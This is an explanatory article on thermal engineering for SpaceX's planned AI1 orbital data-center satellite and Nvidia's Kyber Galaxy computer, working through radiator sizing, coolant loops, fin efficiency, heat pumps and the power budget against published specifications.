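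Nvidia developed the warm-coolant design to save energy and water on Earth, but it is probably the ground rack's most useful feature in orbit. It also limits how hot the radiator can run. When coolant reaches the chips at 45°C and leaves at 55°C, the radiator's surface averages about 45°C, as in the table. A panel at 60°C would need coolant that reaches the chips at about 60°C, which is outside the range Nvidia describes.

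### Hotter chips or a smaller radiator

Nvidia's GPUs throttle at a junction temperature of about 105°C, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference*. That leaves a margin of nearly 20 degrees before throttling, but chips' performance declines well below that limit.

One reason is that transistors leak a little current even when switched off, and the leakage grows steeply with temperature. This current does no computing but produces heat, which raises the temperature and the leakage further. Chip designers can choose transistors that leak less, but these need a higher voltage or switch more slowly.

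Heat also causes errors. Signals on a hot chip generally take longer to arrive, and one that arrives too late for the clock can produce a wrong result, so the chip has to run more slowly to keep a safe margin. A chip also ages about two and a half times as fast at 103°C as at 88°C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common value for silicon. Satellite operators usually can't replace a failed GPU, as a technician could on the ground.

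*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* quantifies part of this trade-off. Its estimates extend Rubin's published operating point to other temperatures, with a suitable type of transistor for each. The energy figures are per token, the unit of text that a language model produces. The last column combines these figures with the paper's radiator sizes to give the radiator area needed for the same number of tokens per second.

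| Radiator | Junction | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°C | about 90°C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 100% |
| 60°C | 105°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 107% |
| 80°C, better cold plates | 105°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 85% |

Running Rubin chips hotter, by going from 45 to 60°C, reduces the radiator area needed per watt by 17 percent. But each token takes 29 percent more energy, so on these figures the same work needs a slightly larger radiator and 29 percent more solar power.

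The 80°C radiator comes out smaller because the paper assumes that better cooling hardware cuts the temperature drop between junction and radiator to 25 degrees. The paper calls this assumption speculative and says that all its values at temperatures other than 45°C need experimental confirmation. Kyber Galaxy's designers also have less freedom than the comparison assumes, since they can't change the type of transistor in a chip that Nvidia already makes.

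Cooling the chips further brings a modest gain. The paper's design, with junctions at 41°C, uses 4 percent less energy per token and has a 9 percent faster clock than the 45°C radiator design. The paper's headline improvement of more than 30 percent is over a design with junctions at 105°C.

The memory may need to stay cooler than the processor. In *Space-CIM*, Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026) simulated a package like Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. This memory stores data as electric charge, which drains faster when hot, so the chip has to spend more time rewriting it. They report that this cuts the usable bandwidth to about 73 percent at 85°C.

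The simulated package had a radiator able to reject 200 watts at 85°C, with temperature limits of 95°C for the processor and 85°C for the memory. Both overheated even when the total heat stayed within 200 watts, and the GPU had to cut its clock speed by more than half. But the memory was bound to exceed its limit, because it has to be hotter than the 85°C radiator for heat to flow between them. Rubin's loop runs cooler, which would avoid that problem. The simulation is better evidence that designers have to budget for the hottest spot and the most heat-sensitive part, because a package's average temperature can hide both.

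The limits also cast doubt on radiator sizes in some published designs. *Orbital Data Centers* warns that a radiator at 350 K is already at 77°C, before counting the temperature drops between it and the chip. With the 41 degrees in the table above, the transistors would reach 118°C. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* calculates that raising the radiator from 350 K to 400 K would increase its ideal output by another 71 percent, provided that the chips stay within their limits. Rubin chips could not, because 400 K is 127°C.

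### Pumping a liquid

The simplest way to carry heat from the cold plates to a distant radiator is a pumped loop in which the coolant stays liquid, known as a single-phase loop. The flow it needs is

*ṁ* = *P* / (*c* × Δ*T*)

where *P* is the heat, *c* the specific heat of the coolant (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree) and Δ*T* the rise in temperature. Water has a specific heat of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree. To carry 150 kW with a rise of 10°C, the pump has to move 3.6 kilograms of water a second, or about 215 litres a minute. Nvidia's mixture stores slightly less heat than pure water and needs about 3.8 kilograms a second.

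The pump's own power is

*P*(pump) = Δ*p* × *ṁ* / (*η* × *ρ*)

where Δ*p* is the pressure that the pump has to supply, *η* its efficiency and *ρ* the density of the coolant. At a pressure of two bar and an efficiency of 50 percent, both assumptions, the pump for 150 kW would draw about 1.4 kW, or 1 percent of the heat it moves.

Pumping the coolant faster soon adds more heat than it helps the radiator shed. If the coolant can be no hotter than 55°C, doubling the flow would halve its temperature rise to 5°C, so it could reach the chips at 50°C and the radiator would average 2.5°C warmer. The radiator could then be about 3 percent smaller. But pressure losses grow roughly with the square of the flow, so the pump would need about eight times the power, and the extra 10 kW would add 7 percent to the heat the radiator must shed.

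If a pump stops, the chips heat up quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* describes a 25-kilogram module that still draws 5 kW after losing its cooling. The module warms by 0.4°C a second, so it uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that hardware on the satellite has to cut the power by itself, because commands from the ground could come too late.

### Letting the coolant boil

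A two-phase loop moves the same heat with far less coolant. The liquid boils in the cold plates, and the vapour flows to the radiator, where it condenses and releases the heat it absorbed. The temperature stays nearly constant throughout. *How to keep it cool*, an article from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, explains the principle with a pot of water, which stays at 100°C while it boils at normal pressure.

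Ammonia boiling at 45°C absorbs about 1,075 kilojoules per kilogram, while water warming by 10°C absorbs only 42. If all the ammonia evaporated, 0.14 kilograms a second would carry 150 kW, which is 4 percent of the flow a water loop would need. A real loop boils only part of its coolant, because a channel wall that runs dry overheats at once. Even if only half the ammonia boiled, the flow would be 8 percent of the water loop's.

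A boiling coolant could also stay near 55°C all the way through the radiator. This would make the radiator about 7 percent smaller than one whose coolant enters at 55°C and leaves at 45°C, averaging 50°C.

Engineers have run small loops of this kind in orbit. *Development of a Thermal Control System with Mechanically Pumped CO2 Two-Phase Loops* (2013) describes the cooling system of AMS-02, a particle detector on the International Space Station. Its loops boil carbon dioxide, use two radiators of 1.22 m² each, and were designed to keep the temperature of the detector's tracker within a range of less than one degree. The same method would work for Rubin with a different coolant, since carbon dioxide can't exist as a liquid above 31°C.

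*Orbital Data Centers* cautions that two-phase loops are more complex and can fail in more ways. They would save Kyber Galaxy little pump power, because the pump in a well-designed water loop uses power equal to only about 1 percent of the heat load. The better reasons to let the coolant boil are thinner pipes, less coolant to launch and a more even radiator temperature.

### Heat pipes and vapor chambers

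A heat pipe is a two-phase loop without a pump. It is a sealed tube that contains a little liquid and has a porous lining called a wick. The liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and the wick draws it back as a paper towel draws up water. A vapor chamber works the same way but is flat, so it can spread heat from a small chip over a whole panel. Neither device has moving parts, so neither is at risk of pump failure.

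Their reach is limited because the wick has to pull the liquid back against friction, which grows with the length of the path. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* puts the reach of a vapor chamber at about one metre. That suits its design, in which each 1.7 by 1.7 metre panel has its own one-kilowatt computer in the middle. In the paper's rough analysis, the temperature drops by only about five degrees between the computer and the panel.

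Kyber Galaxy puts its 72 GPUs in one box. Most of a radiator of 100 m² or more would be too far from that box for a heat pipe's wick, so a pumped liquid has to carry the heat there. Heat pipes can still help inside the radiator by spreading heat between the coolant tubes, as they do in the AMS-02 radiators.

### Weightlessness, vacuum and freezing

A coolant that stays liquid flows through a pipe in orbit much as it does on Earth. When a coolant boils on Earth, gravity separates the bubbles from the liquid without machinery. In orbit, a bubble can stay where it formed and insulate the hot wall behind it, or drift into a pump designed for liquid. The flow has to sweep the bubbles along, and wicks or narrow passages have to hold the liquid where the pump can draw it in. Heat pipes benefit from weightlessness because the wick doesn't have to lift liquid against gravity.

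In a vacuum, any small hole causes a permanent loss of coolant, and the pressure inside the pipes matters more. Ammonia needs about 18 bar to stay liquid at 45°C, so the pipes have to be strong. Water boils at a much lower pressure at that temperature. Boiling just 0.06 kilograms of water a second could carry 150 kW, but the vapour is so thin that it would fill almost a thousand litres each second, compared with about ten for ammonia vapour carrying the same heat. Water vapour therefore suits a flat panel with a one-kilowatt computer but not a long pipe from a 72-GPU system.

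The main argument against sending Nvidia's coolant through the radiator is that it could freeze. Water expands as it freezes and can burst the tubes. The mixture starts to freeze at around −10°C, and a radiator edge-on to the Sun cools towards −93°C if the computers stop. If the coolant also stopped flowing, a radiator with one kilogram of coolant and three kilograms of aluminium per square metre would fall from 45°C to −10°C in about ten minutes.

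*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* still proposes water, partly because a layer of it also shields the electronics from radiation. The design relies on constant sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit to prevent freezing. But a radiator works best out of sunlight, where its water will freeze unless the computers or a heater keep it warm. The carbon dioxide in AMS-02's radiators would also have frozen in the coldest conditions, so its designers chose the direction of flow to let a 60-watt heater prevent this.

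Ammonia stays liquid down to −78°C, which is why the space station uses it in its outdoor loops. But it can corrode copper, the usual material for cold plates. A satellite could keep Nvidia's mixture for the chips and pass the heat to ammonia in a second loop. The heat exchanger between the loops would make the radiator a few degrees cooler, so the radiator would have to be slightly larger.

### Why a long fin radiates less than its area suggests

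The farther heat has to travel through a fin from the tube, the cooler the fin's outer edge becomes and the less it radiates. For a short fin with an even output, the drop from tube to edge is

Δ*T* = *q* × *L*² / (2 × *k* × *t*)

Here *q* is the net heat flux of the panel, *L* is the distance from the tube to the edge, *k* is the conductivity of the metal and *t* is its thickness. Doubling *L* quadruples the temperature drop, because twice as much heat has to travel twice as far.

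Fin efficiency is the heat a fin radiates divided by the heat it would radiate if all of it were as hot as the tube. The following values are for an aluminium fin one millimetre thick that radiates from both faces, with the tube at 50°C. The last column counts the fins on both sides of the tube.

| Tube to fin edge | Temperature at the edge | Fin efficiency | Heat per metre of tube |
|---|---|---|---|
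| 5 cm | 44°C | 95% | 95 W |
| 10 cm | 30°C | 83% | 167 W |
| 20 cm | −2°C | 60% | 241 W |

The 20-centimetre fin has four times the area of the 5-centimetre one but gives off only two and a half times the heat. Its edge is below 0°C, although the coolant is at 50°C.

A thicker fin can be longer at the same efficiency, but doubling the length takes four times the thickness and makes the fin eight times as heavy. Putting the tubes closer together keeps the fins short, but it requires more tubing and coolant and creates more places where debris could make a hole. A better conductor avoids some of the extra weight and tubing. The tether design spreads the heat with sheets of pyrolytic graphite, a form of carbon that conducts heat along its surface several times better than aluminium.

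### Raising the temperature with a heat pump

A heat pump can make the radiator hotter than the chips. It works like a refrigerator, in which a compressor takes in heat at a low temperature and releases it at a higher one. The power it needs is

*W* = *Q* × (*T*(hot) − *T*(cold)) / (*η* × *T*(cold))

where *Q* is the heat it takes in, the temperatures are in kelvin, and *η* compares the machine with the theoretical best. Since the power *W* also becomes heat, the radiator has to get rid of *Q* + *W*.

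With an *η* of 0.5, pumping 150 kW of heat from 45 to 80°C takes about 33 kW of electricity. The radiator must then reject 183 kW, but it shrinks from 160 to about 124 m². *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* assumes that conventional solar arrays produce 408 watts per square metre, so the extra 33 kW needs about 81 m² of cells. The satellite would need 36 m² less radiator but more than twice that area in additional solar array, plus a compressor that has to run for years without repair.

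Running the radiator at higher temperatures takes much more electricity. *Nuclear Thermo-Electric Thruster* (2024) proposes a heat pump that compresses helium, and compares its 10 m² radiator with a system on the space station that rejects up to 70 kW from 170 m². The heat pump provides nearly as much cooling, 67 kW, but its compressor needs 101 kW of electricity. At that ratio, cooling a 150 kW computer would take another 225 kW. In the paper's mildest case, the heat pump provides 12.7 kW of cooling for 5.6 kW of electricity. Scaled up to 150 kW of cooling, it would need 118 m² of radiator and 66 kW of extra power.

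*Powering the Space Elevator* (2026) is more favourable to heat pumps. It suggests a refrigeration loop for a vehicle that climbs a cable into space, and predicts that the loop would use insignificant power compared with the motors. But the motors use megawatts and turn only about 4 percent of that into heat. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a heat pump on the satellite would have to move nearly all of the satellite's power as heat.

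## How do SpaceX and Nvidia plan to cool Kyber Galaxy, and do the numbers work?

SpaceX plans to pump liquid from the computer through large radiator panels that unfold from its AI1 satellite. The only radiator area it has published for AI1 is 110 m². An ideal panel of that size could shed about 103 kW with coolant at 45°C, which Nvidia's ground racks accept. The June 2026 design supplied the computers with an average of 120 kW, and Elon Musk has since raised that to about 160 kW. The plan can work only if SpaceX has enlarged the radiator, the chips can take much warmer coolant, or the computer runs well below full power.

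### The design of June 2026

Musk presented the AI1 satellite in a video on June 8. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* reports that its computers draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, and that it flies at about 600 km. Musk compared that load to one rack of Nvidia's GB300, the generation before Rubin, which draws around 140 kW on the ground. The unfolded satellite is 70 metres wide and 20 metres tall. Quartz reports that its solar array produces 150 kW at 250 watts per square metre, which implies an area of 600 m².

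The cooling system has up to 110 m² of deployable liquid radiator, redundant pumping loops, and shielding against micrometeoroids, grains of rock that can puncture a coolant tube. If the full radiator area were a single panel running the height of the satellite, it would be 5.5 metres wide. The spare loop guards against a failed pump or a leak, but SpaceX has not said whether one loop could handle all the heat. If each loop served half of the panels, losing one would halve the cooling.

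SpaceX has not named the coolant either. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) describes ammonia as more plausible than water. That seems right, since water would freeze in an idle radiator.

SpaceX opened a website for Starmind in July, and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* reported the same 110 m² figure from it. On the site's main page, *STARMIND*, SpaceX promises to cut the power used for cooling "by an order of magnitude" because a satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers or fans.

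This claim is plausible for electricity, since a well-designed loop needs little pump power. But it leaves out the radiator's mass and area, which are the main difficulties in cooling a satellite. The electricity saving would also be smaller compared with Nvidia's own warm-coolant racks, which seldom need chillers.

### From 100 to 250 kilowatts

SpaceX has changed the satellite's power several times. Musk showed an earlier design, called AI Sat Mini, at an event in Austin on March 21. SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* describes it as having 100 kW for its processors and a radiator of about 100 m². Musk said the illustration was to scale, which would make the satellite more than 170 metres long. AI1, shown in June, was less than half that length but had 20 percent more average power for computing and a radiator about 10 percent larger.

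Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), from the newsroom of a Tesla accessories shop, cites a July 16 post on X in which Musk raised AI1's peak power to about 250 kW, with help from batteries, and its average to about 160 kW. The increase let AI1 carry a Vera Rubin NVL72. Musk said the average is lower because GPUs doing inference around the clock use roughly two-thirds of their peak power on average. On August 4, SpaceX named Nvidia as its partner for designing the computers.

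In October, Musk said each AI1 would have solar arrays of more than 250 kW, about 20 percent more than the International Space Station generates, according to Jin (2026) in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, an article on the Russian site iXBT.

| Version | Power for computing | Solar array | Radiator | Width or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, AI Sat Mini | 100 kW | not given | about 100 m² | over 170 m |
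| June, AI1 | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak | 150 kW | up to 110 m² | 70 m |
| July, AI1 | about 160 kW average, 250 kW peak | not given | no new figure | no new figure |
| October, AI1 | 160–210 kW average, about 250 kW peak | over 250 kW | no new figure | over 75 m |

The 250 kW figure from July is a peak that the satellite reaches with the help of batteries, while the one from October is the output of the arrays alone. If the arrays deliver more than 250 kW in almost constant sunlight, the satellite should hardly need batteries to reach a 250 kW peak. Either SpaceX enlarged the arrays between July and October, or Musk was loosely restating the earlier peak.

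A real enlargement would take the array from 600 to 1,000 m², the area needed to produce 250 kW at the June figure of 250 watts per square metre. The satellite's width grew only from 70 to just over 75 metres, so the wings would have to be taller or the cells more efficient.

SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) attributes the 250 kW figure to a different satellite. This is probably a mix-up. Musk was replying to a post that listed the widths of several SpaceX satellites, including Starlink V3 at about 60 metres and AI1 at more than 75.

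None of these reports gives a new radiator area. Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026) has a table that lists 110 m² beside the new power figures, but its specifications come from the June video and the July post, so it is weak evidence that SpaceX kept the old radiator. SpaceX's page still showed the June power figures in August. An engineer who raised the average power by a third would normally enlarge the radiator too, and SpaceX may have done so without announcing it.

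### How hot 110 square metres would have to be

The published figures are enough to calculate the radiator's temperature. Suppose that 110 m² is the panel area, that both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.9, and that the panel is vertical and edge-on to the Sun at 600 km. At 120 kW, each square metre has to shed 1,091 watts of the computers' heat, plus about 108 watts that it absorbs from Earth. The mean surface temperature is then

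*T* = [(1,091 + 108) / (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^¼ = 329 K

or 56°C. The same calculation for the other published power levels gives the following temperatures. The last column shows the panel area that would keep the surface at 45°C instead.

| Heat to reject | Where the figure comes from | Mean surface of a 110 m² panel | Area needed at 45°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | June average | 56°C | 128 m² |
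| 150 kW | June peak | 73°C | 160 m² |
| 160 kW | July average | 79°C | 171 m² |
| 210 kW | highest average in October | 102°C | 224 m² |
| 250 kW | July peak | 118°C | 266 m² |

If the coolant warms by ten degrees as it passes through the computer, it reaches the chips at about the radiator's average surface temperature. The temperatures in the table therefore also approximate the coolant's supply temperature. The June design would send coolant to the chips at about 56°C on average and 73°C during a sustained peak, both above Nvidia's limit of 45°C.

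The chips could probably survive the June average. A 72-GPU system that draws 120 kW would run each GPU at about 1,100 watts, if the power divides among its parts as it does in the ground rack. The transistors would then be about 23 degrees hotter than the coolant, compared with 36 degrees at 1,800 watts, and would reach about 85°C. They get about that hot on the ground at 1,800 watts with 45°C coolant.

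At a sustained 150 kW, the transistors would reach about 108°C, slightly above the 105°C at which Nvidia's GPUs throttle. A 110 m² radiator could handle about 145 kW before the GPUs throttled, though the chips would become slower and less efficient before that. At July's average of 160 kW, they would throttle all the time.

These figures assume an ideal panel with a clear view. If the solar wings and the satellite's body cut the panel's net heat output by 15 percent, its surface has to be about 12 degrees hotter to shed 120 kW. The rest of the satellite also produces heat. In the June design, the solar array supplies 150 kW and the computers use 120 kW, which leaves 30 kW for pumps, power converters, lasers and charging the batteries. If the heat from that 30 kW leaves through the same panels, the radiator runs at 73°C even when the computers draw only their average power.

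Musk has put the radiator's output at 1,400 watts per square metre, or 154 kW over its 110 m², just above the June peak. An ideal two-sided panel reaches that output per square metre at about 75°C, so his figure is physically possible, but that is much hotter than Nvidia's 45°C coolant allows. The output is also too low for the July average, which would require 1,455 watts per square metre continuously.

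SpaceX's 110 m² must be the area of one face of a panel that radiates from both, unless its power figures are wrong. The match with the June peak supports this reading. If the figure counted both faces of a smaller panel, or if only one face radiated, the surface would have to be at 114°C to shed 120 kW, which is too hot for Rubin chips to run.

### What could close the gap

The simplest remedy is a larger radiator. Shedding 160 kW takes 171 m² of radiator at 45°C, or 139 m² at 60°C. Neither size would be unreasonable on a satellite with at least 600 m² of solar array. If the panel and its coolant weigh 4 kg per square metre, which is light but plausible, the extra area would add about 120 to 240 kg.

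SpaceX and Nvidia could also design Kyber Galaxy for warmer coolant. At 60°C, the published 110 m² radiator would shed about 126 kW, enough for the June average. To use warmer coolant, Nvidia would have to improve the cold plates, run each GPU at lower power or accept hotter chips. In its technical post on Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia mentions radiative cooling but gives no coolant temperature.

In the longer term, Musk plans to use a different chip. In March he said the first Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX is planning with Tesla, would mostly make a processor called D3, which SpaceNews describes as designed to run hotter than chips on the ground. If a chip could use coolant at 80°C, 110 m² of radiator could shed about 160 kW. But D3 won't help cool Kyber Galaxy, which uses Rubin.

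SpaceX also has a reason to keep the computer close to Nvidia's ground design. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company intends to use the same form factor in its data centers on Earth. Coolant much above 45°C brings little further benefit there, so benefits in orbit would have to justify most of the cost of redesigning the computer for hotter coolant.

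The satellite could absorb the extra heat from a peak of a minute or two by letting its hardware warm up, but not from a peak that lasted an hour. A 110 m² radiator at four kilograms per square metre and a half-ton computer would together absorb about one megajoule for each degree they warmed. An increase from 160 to 250 kW would therefore heat them by about five degrees in the first minute. Batteries can supply the electricity for a longer peak, but they don't remove the heat.

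### Whether a full NVL72 fits

The June design could not have run an NVL72 at its highest settings, because the ground rack can draw 227 kW and the satellite offered only 150 kW. The July design's peak of 250 kW exceeds the rack's maximum draw by 23 kW, and its average of 160 kW is slightly more than two-thirds of that maximum, or 151 kW. Musk seems to have chosen the new power budget to accommodate the full rack.

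It is unclear whether the 250 kW is for the computers alone. Basenor compares it with the earlier 150 kW, which was for the computing payload, but describes it only as peak power. If it covers the whole satellite, the spare 23 kW also has to run everything else on board.

So the electricity is probably sufficient, and heat is the harder constraint. Radiating an average of 151 kW takes 161 m² of ideal panel at 45°C, but the published area is 110 m², which would limit the system to about 103 kW.

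That limit is close to the 101 kW of Nvidia's inference test, in which the ground rack lost no throughput. A power-capped Kyber Galaxy could therefore do useful inference with the June radiator and a coolant temperature that Nvidia already supports. It would use about two-thirds of the average power Musk announced but lose less than a third of its output, since chips generally do more work per joule when they run more slowly. The case for training is weaker because training draws more power.

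A capped system could not sustain the 3.6 exaflops that Nvidia projects. GeekRadar suggests judging the first flight instead by how long people on Earth wait for a usable result after the satellite photographs something. Any throttling would lengthen that wait without changing the peak figure.

### Whether the satellite can be so light

SpaceX gives AI1 a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kW per ton. If that means peak computing power (150 kW) divided by the mass of the whole satellite, AI1 has a mass of about 2.1 tons. Kyber Galaxy accounts for half a ton, which leaves 1.6 tons for 600 m² of solar array, 110 m² of radiator and everything else.

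The remaining mass, spread over those 710 m², comes to 2.3 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an aluminium sheet less than a millimetre thick. The array and radiator can't account for all of that mass, because the satellite also needs batteries, thrusters, lasers, pumps, power converters and a frame to hold the wings.

The radiator's mass depends on how it is built. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes 5 kilograms per square metre of radiating surface. At that value, a 110 m² panel radiating from both faces would weigh 1.1 tons, leaving about half a ton for the array and all the other equipment, which seems implausibly little. At 2 kilograms per square metre, the lightest value in *Orbital Data Centers*, the panel would weigh 440 kilograms and leave 1.2 tons.

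Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that carbon-fibre panels with selective coatings could reject about 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the space station's era. At those rates, a 150 kW radiator would weigh between 420 and 880 kilograms, instead of more than 11 tons.

Forethought's estimate is for passive panels, but AI1 also needs coolant, pumps and shielding. Forethought also acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators with this performance at the scale an orbital data center would need. SpaceX's mass target is therefore possible, but only if the array and the radiator are both near the light end of what engineers think feasible.

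The result also depends on definitions that SpaceX has not published:

- The power could be the average instead of the peak. A satellite with 120 kW at 70 kW per ton weighs only 1.7 tons, which leaves 1.2 after the computer.
- The mass could exclude the computer. The whole 2.1 tons would then be available for the rest of the satellite, or about 3 kilograms per square metre of array and radiator.
- The ratio dates from June, before the power upgrade. If it still holds, a 250 kW satellite weighs 3.6 tons, and there is room for a larger radiator.

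On any of these readings, the computer had to shrink, because a ground rack of a ton and a half would have taken up about 70 percent of a 2.1-ton satellite's mass. SpaceX expects to put 30 to 50 satellites on each Starship, so every 100 kilograms added to each satellite's radiator would add 3 to 5 tons to a launch.

### What the critics say about heat

The research firm Forrester argues in *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* that heat could limit orbital data centers more than launch capacity does. Forrester says that cooling by radiation takes an enormous surface, especially at several megawatts, and that the radiators would make the satellites heavier and easier for debris to hit.

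Musk has answered such criticism by saying that the radiator is a small fraction of the size of the solar arrays, and at the Austin event he called the argument over radiators a "bizarre debate". He is right about area. AI1's radiator is less than a fifth the size of its array, and even a panel that kept the coolant at 45°C at 250 kW would be only about a quarter the size of a 1,000 m² array. The array therefore makes up most of the area that debris could hit. But Musk's comparison does not address the coolant temperature, so it does not show that the radiator is large enough for its computer.

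Forrester's point about megawatts applies less to AI1 than to what may follow it. At a fixed temperature, radiator area grows in proportion to heat, so cooling each satellite in a fleet of 120 kW satellites is no harder than cooling one alone. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) describes a plan for a million satellites with a total of 120 gigawatts, or 120 kW each. At 110 m² per satellite, the fleet would need 110 square kilometres of radiator, which would be an immense manufacturing job but would not require a bigger panel on any satellite.

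Musk also wants later satellites to have a megawatt of power. If their radiators shed as much heat per square meter as those in the June design, each satellite would need more than 900 m² of radiator. The coolant would have to travel farther, and it would be harder to keep the panels from radiating heat onto one another.

A second objection is that nobody has cooled a satellite like this before. Tom's Hardware points out that the space station's main cooling system rejects only about 70 kW. Musk answered in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", citing its 10,000 satellites in orbit.

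Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, called AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite, according to TechSpot, which also reports that AI1's thermal technology comes from Starlink V3. Musk said in the June video that AI1 leaves out Starlink's complicated antennas and consists mostly of solar cells and a radiator.

The Starlink fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can build thermal hardware in large numbers and keep it working in orbit, but weaker evidence that it can handle heat on this scale. Even the high estimate of 40 kW for a Starlink V2 mini is a quarter of AI1's new average. Leaving out the antennas simplifies the satellite but does not reduce the heat from 72 GPUs.

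The most detailed recent criticism is *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026), from the newsletter Satellite Insights. Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip lifetimes support "a pilot fleet at most". He discloses that he used to work for Viasat, a rival satellite operator that asked regulators to reject Starmind. His conclusion is about hundreds of thousands of satellites, so it is compatible with the calculations above, in which a single AI1 can cool a power-capped NVL72.

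Gartner, another research firm, is harsher. In a report quoted by IBM, it calls the excitement about orbital data centers "peak insanity" and expects no practical applications "for decades, if ever". The quoted remarks are about the whole idea and include no thermal calculation to check against SpaceX's figures.

The more serious version of the objection is about cost. SemiAnalysis argues in *to boldly go the case for space datacenters* that radiators, solar arrays and launches must all become considerably cheaper before computing in space makes sense. Forethought disagrees about the radiators, estimating that thermal hardware would make up 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's total cost if lightweight radiator panels perform as it expects. Both accept that radiation can do the cooling, but they disagree about whether anyone can mass-produce such panels cheaply.

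### The license and the launch dates

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed Starmind on November 25, 2026. Canales reports that the license covers up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km and requires SpaceX to have the first one in orbit by November 2033. The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable, so the license is not an endorsement of the cooling design.

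The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of its satellites higher. The restriction hardly affects cooling, because at 120 kW a radiator at 1,000 km would be less than two degrees cooler than one at 600 km.

SpaceX's schedule is much faster than the license requires, though its dates vary. Notebookcheck and Basenor give early 2027 for the first prototypes and late 2027 for volume production. Quartz reports that SpaceX told investors to expect demonstrations in late 2027 but wrote "as early as 2028" in its filing for the share sale. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 for Kyber Galaxy.

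Basenor also lists a target of one gigawatt of computing in orbit by the end of 2027. That would take 6,250 satellites at 160 kW each, and between 125 and 208 Starship flights to launch them. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, so the target can't be met if the first satellites fly late that year.

Musk expects the Vera Rubin system in the fourth quarter of 2027, several months after the first prototypes are due. If both dates hold, the first AI1 satellites will probably fly without Kyber Galaxy. SpaceX could still test their radiators by heating the coolant with other chips or electric heaters and measuring its temperature when it returns.

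## Where does the power come from, and how does it limit the cooling?

All of the satellite's power comes from sunlight, so the solar array limits how much heat the radiator has to shed over any long period. For each kilowatt, a satellite like AI1 needs about four square metres of array but only about one square metre of ideal radiator at 45°C. Batteries can keep the computers running in Earth's shadow, and can let them draw more power than the array produces for a while. But a battery can supply such a peak for much longer than the coolant can absorb the extra heat, so cooling usually limits how long the peak can last.

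### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. According to Quartz (2026), AI1's array turns 250 of those watts, or 18 percent, into electricity.

Most of the loss occurs in the solar cells. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) assumes a typical cell efficiency of 25 percent and calculates that a five-gigawatt data center would need a 15-square-kilometre array. A real array would have to be larger, because the calculation leaves out every loss after the cells. The next table adds plausible values for those losses. The values for aging and conversion lie within the ranges in *Orbital Data Centers*.

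| Step | Share that remains | Power left per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | – | 1,361 W |
| Conversion in the cells | 25% | 340 W |
| Gaps between cells, pointing errors, warm cells | 85% | 289 W |
| Several years of aging | 85% | 246 W |
| Power converters and cables | 92% | 226 W |

The example satellite in *Orbital Data Centers* needs 5,640 m² of new array to deliver one megawatt to the computers, or 177 watts per square metre. SpaceX's June design for AI1 delivers an average of 200 watts per square metre, which is optimistic by comparison but not implausible.

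About 820 kW of sunlight falls on AI1's 600 m² array. If the array reflects a tenth of it and turns 150 kW into electricity, about 585 kW remains as heat. The array is thin and radiates this heat directly from both faces at about 50°C, so the coolant doesn't have to carry it. The 150 kW of electricity becomes heat inside the satellite, and nearly all of that has to leave through the radiator.

When the computers draw less power, the unused energy stays in the array, which warms to about 65°C if they draw none. Software can therefore throttle the chips without having to get rid of surplus electricity.

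The array is larger than the radiator because it collects light on only one face and converts less than a fifth of it to electricity. The radiator works on both faces and sheds about 940 watts per square metre of panel at 45°C. For 150 kW, the array would be 600 m² and an ideal radiator 160 m². The ratio is similar for the megawatt satellite in *Orbital Data Centers*, whose 2,500 m² of radiating surface would be 1,250 m² of two-sided panel, or 22 percent of the array's area. More efficient cells would shrink the array but not the radiator, since the computers would give off the same amount of heat.

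### The dawn-dusk orbit and its eclipses

The plane of a dawn-dusk orbit has to turn by just under one degree a day to keep facing the Sun as Earth circles the Sun. The gravity of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At an altitude of 600 km, the plane turns at the right speed if it is tilted 97.8 degrees from the equator, which takes the satellite close to the poles.

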